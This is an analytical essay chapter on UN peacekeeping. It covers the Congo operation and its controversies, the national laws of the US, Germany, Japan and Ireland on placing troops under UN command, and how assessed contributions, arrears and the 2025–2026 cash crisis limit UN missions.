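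Responsibility for the September 1961 attack is harder to assign. Conor Cruise O'Brien, the Irish diplomat who represented the UN in Katanga, announced that the secession was over. He later wrote that Mahmoud Khiari, a senior UN official in Leopoldville, had brought him orders to end it. Hammarskjöld was on his way to the Congo when the fighting started, and historians still dispute how much he had approved. He told Tshombe that the UN's side would cease fire automatically because its troops could shoot only in self-defence, but those troops had begun the operation.

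After Hammarskjöld's death the UN had no Secretary-General for six weeks. Senior officials in New York approved the ceasefire terms after consulting the advisory committee. The Soviet Union later called the agreements illegal because the Security Council had not authorised them. The officials replied that they had to save lives. That is a persuasive defence of a truce, but the episode also shows how far the operation could run without the person to whom the Council had entrusted it.

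In January 1963 the new Secretary-General, U Thant, wanted a pause before any advance on Jadotville, and had assured Western governments that there would be one. Indian troops crossed the Lufira River and took the town anyway. Thant sent Bunche to investigate, who blamed a breakdown in communication between New York and Leopoldville. Headquarters could set the rules and choose the officials, but people in the field decided the timing of several crucial steps.

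### The Soviet complaint and the three-man executive

The Soviet Union had voted for the operation but soon accused Hammarskjöld of failing to expel the Belgians and of using the airport and radio closures to help overthrow Lumumba. Its anger grew after Colonel Joseph Mobutu, the army's chief of staff, seized power in September 1960.

UN soldiers guarded Lumumba's house for weeks, but he slipped away on the night of 27 November 1960. The UN ordered its troops not to interfere with his pursuers. Mobutu's soldiers caught and beat him, and in January 1961 the authorities sent him to Katanga. A UN commission later accepted evidence that he died there on 17 January, probably killed by mercenaries in front of Katangese officials. The Soviet Union called Hammarskjöld an organiser of the violence, demanded his dismissal and stopped recognising him as Secretary-General.

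The facts presented to the Council did not support the charge that Hammarskjöld organised Lumumba's murder. The complaint that the UN stood aside is much stronger. Hammarskjöld answered that freeing Lumumba by force would have meant overriding the head of state, whose delegation the General Assembly had seated only days before Lumumba's escape. But he had told Tshombe in September that the rule against intervention did not stop UN troops from protecting civilians, and his representative had refused to recognise Mobutu's regime as a lawful government. The UN could have protected Lumumba from being beaten in custody without restoring him to office.

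In September 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, representing the Western states, the communist states and the neutral ones. He argued that no individual could be neutral between the blocs. The three would have had to agree, so each bloc could have stopped an operation after the Security Council had approved it. Lefever and Joshua call this a demand for a Secretariat subject to a communist veto, though the West would also have had a veto.

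The proposal addressed a real gap in the veto power. A permanent member could veto a resolution but had little say in how the Secretary-General carried it out, and it could not end an operation by itself. In February 1961 the Soviet Union asked the Council to close the Congo mission within a month, and eight members voted against. But under the proposal, three executives would have had to agree on daily administration, including the UN's civilian work, just as the members of the Military Staff Committee had to agree. Hammarskjöld said he would stay as long as the smaller and uncommitted states wanted him. Most of them did not support Khrushchev's plan, and in November 1961 the Soviet Union accepted Thant as sole Acting Secretary-General.

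### France, Belgium and the states that withdrew troops

France objected that the UN was interfering in a country's internal affairs, and it abstained on four of the five resolutions in the table. It wanted the UN to work with Kasa-Vubu and other lawful authorities, and it warned against new financial commitments before order had returned. France and the Soviet Union later refused to pay their shares of the operation's cost.

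Belgium said it had intervened to protect its citizens from mutinous soldiers, and that the UN had no right to make the Congolese dismiss Belgian advisers. It had a fair point about civilian technicians, since a government can normally hire whom it likes. But that argument did not apply to Katanga, which no state recognised and where 208 Belgian professional soldiers were still serving in June 1961. Belgium also complained about harm to its citizens, and in 1965 the UN agreed to pay it $1.5 million to settle their claims.

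Several African and Asian governments had the opposite complaint, that the UN was too passive towards Tshombe and Mobutu. After Lumumba's arrest, Guinea, Morocco, the United Arab Republic (Egypt), Indonesia and Yugoslavia decided to withdraw their contingents. Sudan followed in March 1961. Ceylon, which had also announced a withdrawal, told the Council that the force had remained a passive spectator of lawlessness.

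These withdrawals threatened the operation just as the Council gave it more to do. The United Nations yearbook puts the force at 17,500 in February 1961, falling to 14,500 if Indonesia and Morocco took their troops home. Its commanders wanted about 23,000, a figure it never reached. India filled much of the gap with a brigade, but insisted that the UN not use its soldiers to suppress popular movements or serve partisan ends. The Secretary-General could interpret the mandate, but he depended for troops on governments that agreed with his interpretation.

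### The defence of the operation

Hammarskjöld said he could not let any government turn the UN's soldiers into its national army. He pointed out that the Council had never invoked Article 42, the Charter's provision for military enforcement. In December 1960 he told members who wanted more force that they should change the mandate and provide the means. His supporters thought that without the UN, the Soviet Union and the United States would have armed rival Congolese governments and perhaps fought each other.

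Nobody can test that prediction, but both powers were already involved in the Congo and neither sent combat units. Dorn and Langille (2023) argue that the use of force let the UN prevail and kept the country whole. Roberts judges that the operation "succeeded, but at a huge price". The New York Review of Books counts it among the failures of Cold War peacekeeping. Part of the disagreement is about what the UN was there to do. The operation ended the secession of Katanga but did not leave a government able to keep order. According to Lefever and Joshua, rebels held about a fifth of the country when the last UN troops left on 30 June 1964.

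### Did the Congo turn states against an autonomous force?

Later mandates gave the Secretary-General less discretion. The force sent to Egypt in 1956 had no end date, but in March 1964 the Council authorized a force in Cyprus for only three months at a time, and told Thant to settle its size and composition in consultation with Cyprus, Greece, Turkey and Britain. When the UN returned to Sinai in 1973, the Secretary-General had to refer any matter affecting the force's nature or effectiveness to the Council. The UN also avoided the methods it had used in the Congo. *Peacekeepers in Combat* (Dorn 2014) describes the Congo mission as the only UN peace operation to have used bombers.

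The timing suggests that the Congo operation made governments more careful about open-ended mandates. It does not prove this, because the dispute over paying for the operation also encouraged short mandates, and three outside powers had treaty rights in Cyprus.

Governments were already reluctant to commit troops to the UN in advance before the Congo operation, as the Article 43 talks and the replies to the 1951 request had shown. The Soviet attack on the office of Secretary-General also had a precedent in Moscow's refusal, from 1951, to deal with Hammarskjöld's predecessor, Trygve Lie, because he had supported the UN action in Korea. The Congo gave opponents of an autonomous force a vivid example, but most governments had already declined to create such a force.

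The Congo operation did not permanently turn governments against UN troops using force either. Dorn and Langille (2023), in *The Evolution of the Use of Force in Peacekeeping*, describe how political will and means fell short in Bosnia, Somalia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and how forceful operations followed in Sierra Leone, Haiti and elsewhere. In 2013 the Council unanimously created a Force Intervention Brigade of about 3,000 soldiers to attack armed groups in the eastern Congo. This time it explicitly ordered offensive operations on the side of the Congolese government, for an initial period of one year. It also stated that the brigade set no precedent. Clingendael's *The tricky business of using greater force in UN peace operations* finds that governments have become more willing to authorise such force than to accept its risks or supply the capabilities it needs.

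## National laws on placing troops under UN command

Governments that decline to promise troops to the UN often point to their own constitutions, as Stettinius did at Dumbarton Oaks. The United States, Germany, Japan and Ireland have since had to settle what their laws allow. None of their constitutions plainly forbids lending troops to the UN, although Japan's comes close to forbidding it for enforcement.

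### Command, control and recall

In July 1993 militiamen in Mogadishu, the Somali capital, killed three Italian soldiers of the UN force and drove the Italians from a checkpoint. The UN's commanders wanted the Italians to retake it by force. General Bruno Loi, who led the Italian contingent, instead consulted Rome and negotiated with local elders, and his men returned to the post without a fight. UN officials complained that he would not act on their orders until his own government had approved them, but Italy refused their request to replace him.

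The UN's force commander, a Turkish general, had operational control of the Italians, so he could give them tasks such as retaking the checkpoint. Italy kept full command, which also covers discipline, promotion, organisation and the choice of the contingent's commander, so only Italy could dismiss Loi. Italy also had the right to recall its troops. It moved them out of Mogadishu later that summer and brought them home early in 1994.

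The UN's formal authority over tasks is firm. A United Nations (2019) policy gives the head of a mission's military component "UN operational command and control" over all its military units. The United Nations' *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2026), a training text, still treats it as the governing policy. In a 1994 report, the Secretary-General listed the limits on this authority: the Council's mandate, the mission's area and the period the contributing state has agreed to, with adequate notice if it wants to leave sooner. None of these limits entitles a contingent to clear each order with its government.

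Contingents still consult their own governments about UN orders. In 2014 the United Nations oversight office described a "de facto dual line of command" over the use of force, and cited it as one reason peacekeepers routinely avoided force when civilians came under attack. According to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020), the same report openly referred to orders from capitals that conflicted with those of UN commanders. A force commander can complain to UN headquarters, which can complain to the contingent's government, but neither can punish an officer who waits for his government's answer.

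### The bargain in the Participation Act

Congress passed the UN Participation Act in December 1945, when it expected the United States to conclude a special agreement fairly soon. Section 6, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, authorises the President to negotiate such an agreement with the Security Council. Congress must then approve it by an Act or a joint resolution, which takes an ordinary majority in each house instead of the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. Once it is approved, the President can supply the agreed forces whenever the Council calls for them under Article 42, without going back to Congress. The section does not authorise the President to supply anything beyond the agreement.

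Scheffer gives the example of an agreement for 20,000 soldiers. If the Council called for 15,000, the President could send them at once. If it called for 30,000, he could send 20,000 but would have to ask Congress for the rest. Scheffer explains that Congress had police actions in mind and intended to play a larger role if the Council wanted to wage a war. But section 6 does not distinguish between police actions and wars. It limits the number of troops, so Congress's main protection against an unwanted war was to keep the agreement small. The army also preferred a small agreement, according to Ridgway's 1947 memorandum.

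No president has used section 6, because the Council never opened negotiations on an agreement. When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman sent troops without asking Congress, relying on his powers as commander-in-chief and on the Council's resolutions. Critics say he evaded the Act, since Congress had insisted on approving in advance any forces for the Council. His defenders can reply that section 6 only withholds authority for extra troops and doesn't take away whatever powers the President has under the Constitution. Either way, Korea probably made section 6 less attractive to later presidents, because a president who can join a coalition on his own authority gains little from an agreement that Congress must approve first.

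Congress added a smaller power in 1949. Section 7 of the Act lets the President lend the UN up to 1,000 members of the armed forces as observers, guards or other non-combatants. They may serve only in efforts to settle disputes peacefully, not in enforcement under Chapter VII. The President must find each time that the loan is consistent with the national interest.

### Somalia and the American rules of 1994

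On 3 and 4 October 1993, eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu during a raid to capture aides of the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid. The raiding force was under American command, though several thousand American supply troops elsewhere in Somalia were under UN operational control. Many Americans nevertheless blamed the UN. Malaysian and Pakistani armoured vehicles from the UN force helped rescue the survivors. The battle was, if anything, evidence against having two separate chains of command in one city.

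Clinton announced within days that American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. Congress then cut off funding for the operation after that date and required American combat troops in Somalia to serve under American commanders. Because Clinton had already chosen the date, James P. Terry, an American military lawyer, overstates Congress's role when he writes that its amendments forced the withdrawal.

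On 3 May 1994 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25), which set rules for American support of peace operations. The review that produced it was under way before the Mogadishu raid. Itoh circulated a draft on 16 September 1993, more than two weeks before the raid (*Memorandum from William H. Itoh for Leon Fuerth et al*, 1993). *Orchestrating Peace Operations* (Langford, 1999) says that the raid led to this "restrictive" directive, which can't be the whole explanation, although the losses may well have made the final text stricter.

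Under the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-25* (1994), the President never gives up command of American forces. He may place them under a UN commander's operational control, case by case, but becomes less likely to do so as the American role grows. Large American contingents in operations likely to involve combat should ordinarily serve under American command, in NATO or in a coalition. According to the public summary, the U.S. Department of State's *Clinton Administration Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1996), a UN commander may not change the mission of American troops, send them outside the agreed area, split up their units, divide their supplies, or discipline or promote any of them.

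American officers also keep a separate line to their own superiors. If an officer thinks an order is illegal or outside the agreed mandate, and can't resolve the matter with the UN commander, he refers it to them. Under this rule, an American in Loi's position should probably have obeyed the order to retake the checkpoint, since a UN force with a mandate to use force could lawfully do that. But the US government also reserved the right to end its participation at any time and to do whatever it thought necessary to protect its troops, so it could still avoid carrying out a lawful order it disliked.

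The directive also ruled out Article 43 agreements "at this time", and the public summary rejected a standing UN army and the earmarking of particular American units. Scheffer, then a legal adviser at the American mission to the UN, explains the administration's position with reasons of policy, none of which depends on the Constitution. The Council had not started negotiations with anyone, UN peacekeeping still lacked the staff and equipment it needed, and officials wanted "to get peacekeeping right first". He adds that American commanders, like those of other countries, naturally resisted an arrangement that might put their troops under UN command.

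A president can change such a policy without Congress. Barack Obama issued new guidance that left PDD-25 in force wherever the two did not conflict (White House, 2015). The statute has proved harder to change. PDD-25 proposed lifting the restrictions in section 7, but the limit of 1,000 non-combatants is still in the U.S. Code.

### Germany

For years West German governments said their constitution, the Basic Law, barred them from sending armed forces to fight outside the NATO area. But by 1993 German airmen were helping to monitor a flight ban over Bosnia, and about 1,700 German soldiers were supporting the UN in Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats went to court, and so did the Free Democrats, who belonged to the governing coalition.

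On 12 July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Article 24 of the Basic Law, which lets Germany join a system of collective security, also lets it take on the military tasks that normally come with membership. Because Article 24 dates from 1949, the Court's reading meant that the ban governments had cited for years had never existed.

The Court did find that the government had broken the constitution by not asking the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Every deployment of armed forces needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance and by a simple majority. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must bring the troops back if the Bundestag demands it. Under a 2005 law, the Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

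A vote on each deployment is hard to reconcile with the advance consent that Article 43 called for. But the judgment allows the legislature to reduce the Bundestag's role where a treaty already specifies in detail how integrated forces may operate. A precise special agreement might therefore justify a lighter procedure, though the Bundestag probably could not give up its vote as completely as Congress offered to do in 1945.

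### Japan

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. Japanese governments have long read it as forbidding them to join a UN force whose mission involves fighting. The 1992 law on cooperation with UN peacekeeping therefore requires a ceasefire, the consent of the host country and the parties to the conflict, and an impartial operation. If any of these conditions lapses, Japan can suspend its work or withdraw. The law also restricted the use of weapons to what was necessary to protect lives.

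The Diet, Japan's parliament, froze participation by Japanese troops in infantry tasks such as patrolling buffer zones. The first contingent, about 600 engineers, went to Cambodia in 1992 to repair roads and bridges. The Diet lifted the freeze only in 2001, and units still need its approval for those tasks. Amendments in 2015 allowed troops to go to the aid of other UN staff under attack, but kept the basic conditions.

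Under Japanese law, the government's instructions to its peacekeepers must follow those of the UN Secretary-General's representatives, except on whether to suspend their work. The government also decides whether the legal conditions for deployment still hold, which gives it considerable freedom. In July 2016, fighting killed hundreds of people in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, where Japanese engineers were serving. The engineers described combat in their logs, but the government maintained that this was not combat in the legal sense and kept them there until May 2017.

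### Ireland and the triple lock

Irish law requires UN approval for military operations abroad. According to Mondaq's *The Art Of Defending*, a contingent of twelve or more needs government approval, a resolution of the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and a mandate from the Security Council or the General Assembly. A smaller contingent doesn't need the Dáil's vote but still needs the mandate. The Irish Times' *Major Dáil row on the cards* (2026) traces this "triple lock" to the defeat of a European Union treaty in a 2001 referendum, after which the government wanted to reassure voters about neutrality. The name dates from then, but the requirement of a UN mandate goes back to a 1960 law, which parliament passed when it sent troops to the Congo.

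Ireland's triple lock forced it to withdraw from Operation Irini, the EU's naval mission to enforce the arms embargo on Libya, after the Security Council resolution behind the mission lapsed on 24 May 2026. Helen McEntee, the defence minister, said her government would have decided differently without the lock.

McEntee's Defence (Amendment) Bill would end the requirement for a UN mandate. The government could send fewer than fifty troops on its own and would need a Dáil vote for more. The Dáil approved the Bill in principle by 79 votes to 71, according to The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill passes Dáil vote amid Opposition anger* (2026). McEntee called it "absolutely crazy" that the five permanent members had a say over Irish deployments. The opposition argued that the Bill would remove a safeguard of neutrality, and Sinn Féin demanded a referendum.

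Opponents also point out that the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, could supply the mandate. They are right about the law, but this route offers little practical help because it has not been used for more than sixty years. The Irish Times dates the last mission sanctioned by the Assembly to the 1950s, though the Assembly also approved a small force for West New Guinea in 1962. The Council had also approved no new peacekeeping mandate since 2014, according to The Irish Times' *Reform of 'triple lock' for overseas military missions to begin in autumn* (2025).

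Ireland also faces a deadline. Reilly's *Triple lock vote* reports that the country was about to send 294 soldiers to Lebanon for the final rotation of a UN mission that ends on 31 December 2026. If a successor force lacked a UN mandate, Ireland could not send more than a small number of troops under the present law.

After the October vote the Bill still faced line-by-line scrutiny in committee. Fourteen backbenchers from Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, had signed a letter of concern in June. McEntee has promised amendments to win over such critics, according to Head Topics' *Irish Peace Enforcement Troops Still Require UN Mandate Under New Defence Bill*. One would confirm in law that peace enforcement needs the Security Council's authorisation. Another would require governments to consider any relevant Assembly resolution, without binding them to follow it. Paul Murphy, an opposition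 member, called the first a partial rollback and doubted that its wording was watertight.

### What the law forbids

| Country | Approval for a deployment | Legal limits on the mission | Could it promise troops in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Under section 6, the President alone, once Congress has approved a special agreement | The forces and facilities in the agreement | Yes; section 6 provides for it |
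| Germany | The Bundestag, normally beforehand | A place within a collective security system such as the UN | Perhaps, but the Bundestag would probably keep a vote |
| Japan | The cabinet, and also the Diet for infantry tasks | Ceasefire, consent and impartiality | For peacekeeping, subject to these conditions; hardly for enforcement |
| Ireland (present law) | The government, and the Dáil for larger contingents | A UN mandate | It could name units, but the Dáil would still vote before sending a larger contingent |

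Americans who think their constitution forbids UN command make two main arguments. The first is that only Congress can declare war, so it cannot hand that decision to the Security Council. The second is that the President is commander-in-chief, so he cannot put American soldiers under a foreign general. The first argument is stronger, because a special agreement would let the Council call for troops in a war that Congress had never debated. But Congress would have set the size of the force, and the United States could veto any call. The second argument conflicts with long practice. According to the State Department's summary, American troops have served under foreign operational control since the Revolutionary War.

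American courts have avoided deciding whether the Constitution forbids service under UN command. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear UN insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, and a court-martial convicted him of disobeying an order. He argued that the deployment was unlawful, partly because it broke the limits in section 7, but the courts treated its lawfulness as a political question that they could not decide. His conviction stood, but the case neither supports nor refutes the constitutional claim.

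Congress has tried to restrict the president's power to place troops under UN control. In December 1995 Clinton vetoed a defence bill partly because it contained such a restriction. The Justice Department advised in 1996 that a similar bill would be unconstitutional, though its lawyers had an interest in protecting presidential power. In 1999 Congress made some payments of American debts to the UN conditional on the UN having taken no steps towards Article 43 agreements, the kind of agreement Congress had authorised in 1945. The statute put this condition under the heading of a "standing army".

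Most of these limits would not bind individual volunteers. Section 6 covers American forces that the President makes available, the German ruling covers the German armed forces, and the Irish and Japanese laws cover people whom their governments send. An Irish civilian could sign a contract with the UN without a vote in the Dáil. Serving soldiers would need their own army's permission to leave, so governments could still withhold many of the best-trained recruits.

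Laws against foreign recruitment might also hinder a UN army. American law makes it a crime to enlist people on American soil for the service of a foreign state, and German law punishes anyone who recruits Germans for the military service of a foreign power. The UN is not a state, but nobody has tested whether these laws would apply to a UN army. A country that wanted to host the army's recruiting offices or barracks would probably have to pass a new law.

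Scheffer saw a volunteer force's freedom from national checks as a reason to distrust it. PDD-25 required officials to weigh a mission's aims, costs and risks before sending troops, and he feared that Council members would act without weighing these if volunteers were available. A government can apply the same tests before it votes in the Council, as PDD-25 also required, but it has less reason to apply them strictly when its own soldiers would not be sent.

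## Who pays, and how payers limit UN operations

Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to pay the shares of the organisation's expenses that the General Assembly sets, even for missions they dislike or send no soldiers to. But the UN has never found a reliable way to collect from a large country that won't pay. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for some missions in the 1960s, and the United States now owes about $2.9 billion for peacekeeping.

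### From mandate to bill

The Security Council creates a mission and sets its maximum size. The Secretariat then works out the cost. The General Assembly's Fifth Committee, on which every member sits, negotiates the budget, and the Assembly adopts it. A budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so no single country can block it. The UN then sends each member a separate bill for each mission, due within thirty days.

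A country's share of peacekeeping costs is based on its share of the UN's regular budget, which covers headquarters and much of the civilian work. A United Nations resolution bases these regular shares mainly on national income. According to a United Nations note on the scale, poorer countries get discounts of up to 90 per cent on peacekeeping, and the five permanent members of the Security Council make up the difference in proportion to their regular shares. The General Assembly introduced this surcharge in 1973 because it held that permanent members have a special responsibility for peace.

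Judging by the rates in the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*, the 2026 surcharge makes each permanent member's share of peacekeeping costs about 1.188 times its share of the regular budget. The American share therefore rises from 22 per cent to about 26.14 per cent. Japan and Germany have no permanent seats and pay no surcharge, yet they contribute more than Britain or France.

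| Country | Regular share, 2025–27 | Peacekeeping share, 2026 | Share of a $5.1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00% | 26.14% | $1,333 million |
| China | 20.00% | 23.77% | $1,212 million |
| Japan | 6.93% | 6.93% | $353 million |
| Germany | 5.69% | 5.69% | $290 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.99% | 4.74% | $242 million |
| France | 3.86% | 4.58% | $234 million |
| Russia | 2.09% | 2.49% | $127 million |

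Member states owe very different amounts for the same mission. At 2025 rates, the United States owed $168 million of one United Nations bill of about $642 million for the mission in the Central African Republic. A least developed country with the lowest regular share, 0.001 per cent, would have owed about $640.

The UN uses part of the money to reimburse the governments that lend it troops. It pays them a flat monthly rate for each soldier, which was $1,448 from July 2022, and separate rates for vehicles and other equipment. In June 2026 the Assembly agreed on a new single rate for personnel. Each government pays its own soldiers and waits for the UN to reimburse it. When the UN runs short, it pays late, so countries such as Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh are in effect lending it money.

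The UN peacekeeping budget for July 2026 to June 2027 is $5.1 billion. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* calls this a 10 per cent cut, but Mishra (2025), in *General Assembly approves $5.4 billion UN peacekeeping budget for 2025-2026*, put the previous budget at $5.38 billion, which would make the cut about 5 per cent.

### The refusal to pay for Suez and the Congo

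The Soviet Union refused from the start to pay for the UN force sent to Egypt in 1956. It argued that Britain, France and Israel had caused the trouble and should pay. It also held that only the Security Council could raise armed forces, and that the special agreements under Article 43 should settle who paid for them. It later refused to pay for the Congo operation on similar grounds. France had paid for the force in Egypt but would not pay for the Congo operation. It held that the Assembly could only recommend such operations, so it could not use a budget vote to make members support them.

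Other members fell behind too, and by 1961 the UN was running out of cash. That December the Assembly authorised the sale of $200 million in bonds and asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of the two forces were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. If they were, every member had a legal duty to pay its share.

In July 1962, the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of the forces in Egypt and the Congo were UN expenses under Article 17 of the Charter. The majority in *Certain Expenses* noted that the article refers to expenses in general. Another of its paragraphs mentions the "administrative budgets" of other agencies, so the drafters knew how to limit the word when they wanted to. The majority also rejected the claim that the General Assembly had taken over the Security Council's job. They agreed with the supporters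 of Uniting for Peace that the Assembly has some responsibility for peace too, and held that the Charter reserves only coercive action to the Council. The force in Egypt was there with Egypt's consent, and the Court held that the Congo operation was not enforcement against a state either.

The Court also rejected the Soviet argument about Article 43. It pointed out that a special agreement could itself have required the UN to pay for the troops, and it said the Charter did not leave the Council powerless in an emergency without such agreements. This reasoning gave later operations, including ones with far more fighting, a legal basis that the Charter's drafters had not provided.

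Finally, the Court presumed that spending was lawful if it served one of the UN's purposes. Even if the wrong UN body had ordered an operation, the UN might still owe the money, much as a company can be bound by a contract that an officer had no authority to sign. Bohdan Winiarski, the Court's Polish president, dissented because he thought the Charter's drafters had deliberately accepted that the UN would be unable to take some useful actions, in order to protect the division of powers between its organs. His objection has some force, because the presumption lets a majority bill a minority for almost anything the majority calls peacekeeping. But without it, any member could have cited a legal dispute over the mandate as a reason not to pay.

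### The failure to enforce Article 19

The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962 by 76 votes to 17, but the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears equal its contributions for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly is satisfied that the member could not avoid falling behind.

The Soviet Union passed this limit in 1964 and France at the start of 1965. The United States insisted that the penalty was automatic. The Soviet Union hinted that it might leave the UN if the Assembly applied the penalty, and most other members wanted to keep it in the UN without openly abandoning the rule.

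The Assembly avoided the choice by holding almost no votes. The session opened on 1 December 1964, and its president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, declared proposals adopted only if nobody objected. He filled seats on the Security Council by asking delegations privately whom they preferred. Albania forced a vote in February 1965, and the United States did not object, treating it as a procedural matter. The session then ended with most of its work undone.

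In August 1965 the new American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, stopped demanding that the UN enforce its members' legal duty to pay for its operations. He said his government still thought it was right about the law, but recognised that most members would not enforce it. If others could refuse to pay for operations they opposed, the United States claimed the same freedom. Three years earlier, 76 governments had endorsed the duty when doing so had no consequences for them, but many of them backed away once enforcing it might have driven a superpower out of the UN.

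Small debtors still risk losing their votes. In 2024 a United Nations committee recommended letting Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep theirs despite their debts. The United States may also be near the limit, which is two years' worth of bills. Mail & Guardian's *UN Peacekeeping in Crisis* (2026), a commentary, put total US debt in September 2026 at about $4.2 billion. The US is billed roughly $1.4 billion a year for peacekeeping and $0.7 billion for the regular budget, so two years' bills also come to about $4.2 billion. This comparison is rough, and the UN's own count would settle the matter, but the General Assembly may soon have to decide whether to take away the United States' vote, a question it avoided in 1964 with the Soviet Union.

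### The American cap

In 1994 the US Congress barred the government from paying more than 25 per cent of the UN's peacekeeping costs from late 1995. The US share was then above 30 per cent. In 2000 the other members agreed to lower it in stages, and for years Congress temporarily raised the cap to match what the UN charged. Since 2017 Congress has kept the cap at 25 per cent.

The UN doesn't recognise the cap, so the unpaid part becomes debt. At present it is:

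(26.14% − 25%) × $5.1 billion ≈ $58 million a year.

That is about 1 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, and at this rate the debt would take fifty years to reach $2.9 billion. The cap therefore accounts for only a small part of the US debt. *UN Budget, Explained* (2025) put the arrears at about $1.1 billion in March 2025 and attributed them to the cap and late or missed payments together. It comes from the Better World Campaign, an American group that lobbies for UN funding. Even if the two totals were counted slightly differently, the debt must have grown by well over $1 billion in the next eighteen months, while the cap added less than $100 million.

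This happened mostly because President Trump's administration paid only part of the bills, not because Congress voted too little money. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* records that Congress provided $1.37 billion for peacekeeping in the 2024 financial year, close to a full 25 per cent. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled $361 million it had already approved.

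### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 the UN expected to be about $2 billion short for the coming year's peacekeeping and told missions to cut spending by 15 per cent, according to Lebanon24's *مليارات مفقودة وعمليات تتقلّص.. أزمة تضرب قوات الأمم المتحدة*. The mission in South Sudan closed or shrank about ten offices and bases. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo cut staff and activities by about 30 per cent in some areas, which made remote and dangerous places harder to reach.

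The UN had 60,081 uniformed peacekeepers in June 2024 and 44,208 two years later, a fall of 26 per cent. The shortage of money does not explain the whole fall, because the Congo mission had already begun a gradual withdrawal.

One of the UN's own rules made the crisis worse. Suppose members owe $100 million for a mission but pay only $70 million, so the mission spends $70 million. Under the old rule, the UN treated the other $30 million as unspent and credited it against members' future bills, although it had never received the money. It then started the next year with less income, and the same members still owed it money. In June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN returns only cash it holds. The UN's controller said this reduced what the UN would have to return over the next twelve months from $1.5 billion to about $320 million.

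The change does not force any member to pay. In September 2026 the United States paid $102 million for peacekeeping, less than a tenth of its annual share. India's delegate told the Fifth Committee that members owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping by October, up from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that he attributed about 88 per cent of this debt to two unnamed countries. If the United States was one of them and owed $2.9 billion, the other owed about $700 million.

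The number of missions was also falling. The Western Sahara mission closed on 31 October 2026 after 35 years. The force in Lebanon, which still had around 7,500 peacekeepers in November, was preparing in December to stop work at the end of the month. Kossaify (2026), in *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, reported no word of a replacement. In November the Council extended the Central African mission but lowered its ceiling by 2,046 soldiers, or about 15 per cent, to 12,000, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of UN peacekeeping mission in CAR* (2026). The mission had already shrunk by the same proportion for lack of money.

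### Whether money is a second veto

Withholding money breaks a legal duty, takes months to have an effect and usually leaves a smaller mission in place, whereas a veto is legal, costs nothing and stops a decision at once. The damage a government can do by withholding also depends on its share of the budget. Russia has the same veto as the United States, but if it withheld everything it owes, the peacekeeping budget would lose a fortieth of its income.

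The Council, not unpaid bills, caused the two closures of late 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that favoured autonomy under Moroccan rule, and a rival Russian text for a one-year renewal did not get the nine votes it needed, according to allAfrica's *UN Peacekeeping Chief Warns of 'Security Vacuum'*. In Lebanon, the Council had decided in August 2025, under American pressure, to renew the force one last time. The following June, 137 members of the General Assembly voted to fund it and four, including the United States, voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. The Assembly could provide $446 million over American objections, but it could not keep the force in Lebanon past the Council's deadline.

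Permanent members occasionally use their veto over money. Roberts notes that in May 1993 Russia vetoed a resolution on financing the UN force in Cyprus. The force had relied on voluntary contributions since 1964, but these never covered its costs, so the countries supplying troops had paid much of the difference. Later that month Russia accepted a compromise under which Cyprus and Greece would keep contributing and all UN members would share the rest.

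As in Cyprus, other governments can sometimes fill a gap. In the 1960s the UN sold about $170 million of its bonds, and the United States bought nearly half. The Congo operation continued despite the Soviet and French refusals to pay, and it defeated Katanga. The present shortfall comes from the largest payer instead of two smaller ones, and no government has offered help on that scale. China would have to more than double its contribution to replace the American share.

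Separate bills also let a government choose between missions, as France did in the 1960s. The United States now owes billions for peacekeeping. But it helps direct the force in Haiti, and it welcomed the first full year of assessed funding for the UN office that supports that force. Other members will pay about three-quarters of the office's cost. A large debtor can therefore shrink missions it dislikes and have the rest of the UN share the cost of those it wants. This gives it a great deal of influence but not a veto, because withholding money works only on existing missions and only as long as nobody else covers the shortfall.

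### Paying a force between crises

A standing force would be more vulnerable than a temporary mission to members withholding money. The UN can close a mission's budget when the mission ends, but it would owe a standing force wages, training, housing and pensions every month, including in years when the Security Council could not agree to use it. Members could lose patience with paying for soldiers who had no visible work. Scheffer records that Boutros-Ghali called even a rapid reaction force of national units, waiting in their own countries, a "complicated and expensive arrangement".

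Soldiers in a standing UN force would also have no other employer. When the UN is late in paying for a Nepalese battalion, Nepal's army still pays the soldiers. Members of a standing force would depend directly on what member states send, as the UN's civilian staff do. In May 2026 UN officials warned that cash for the regular budget would last only until mid-August. An American payment of $725 million in September then secured salaries for a while. Civilians may put up with that uncertainty, but an unpaid armed force may lose its best people or become dangerous.

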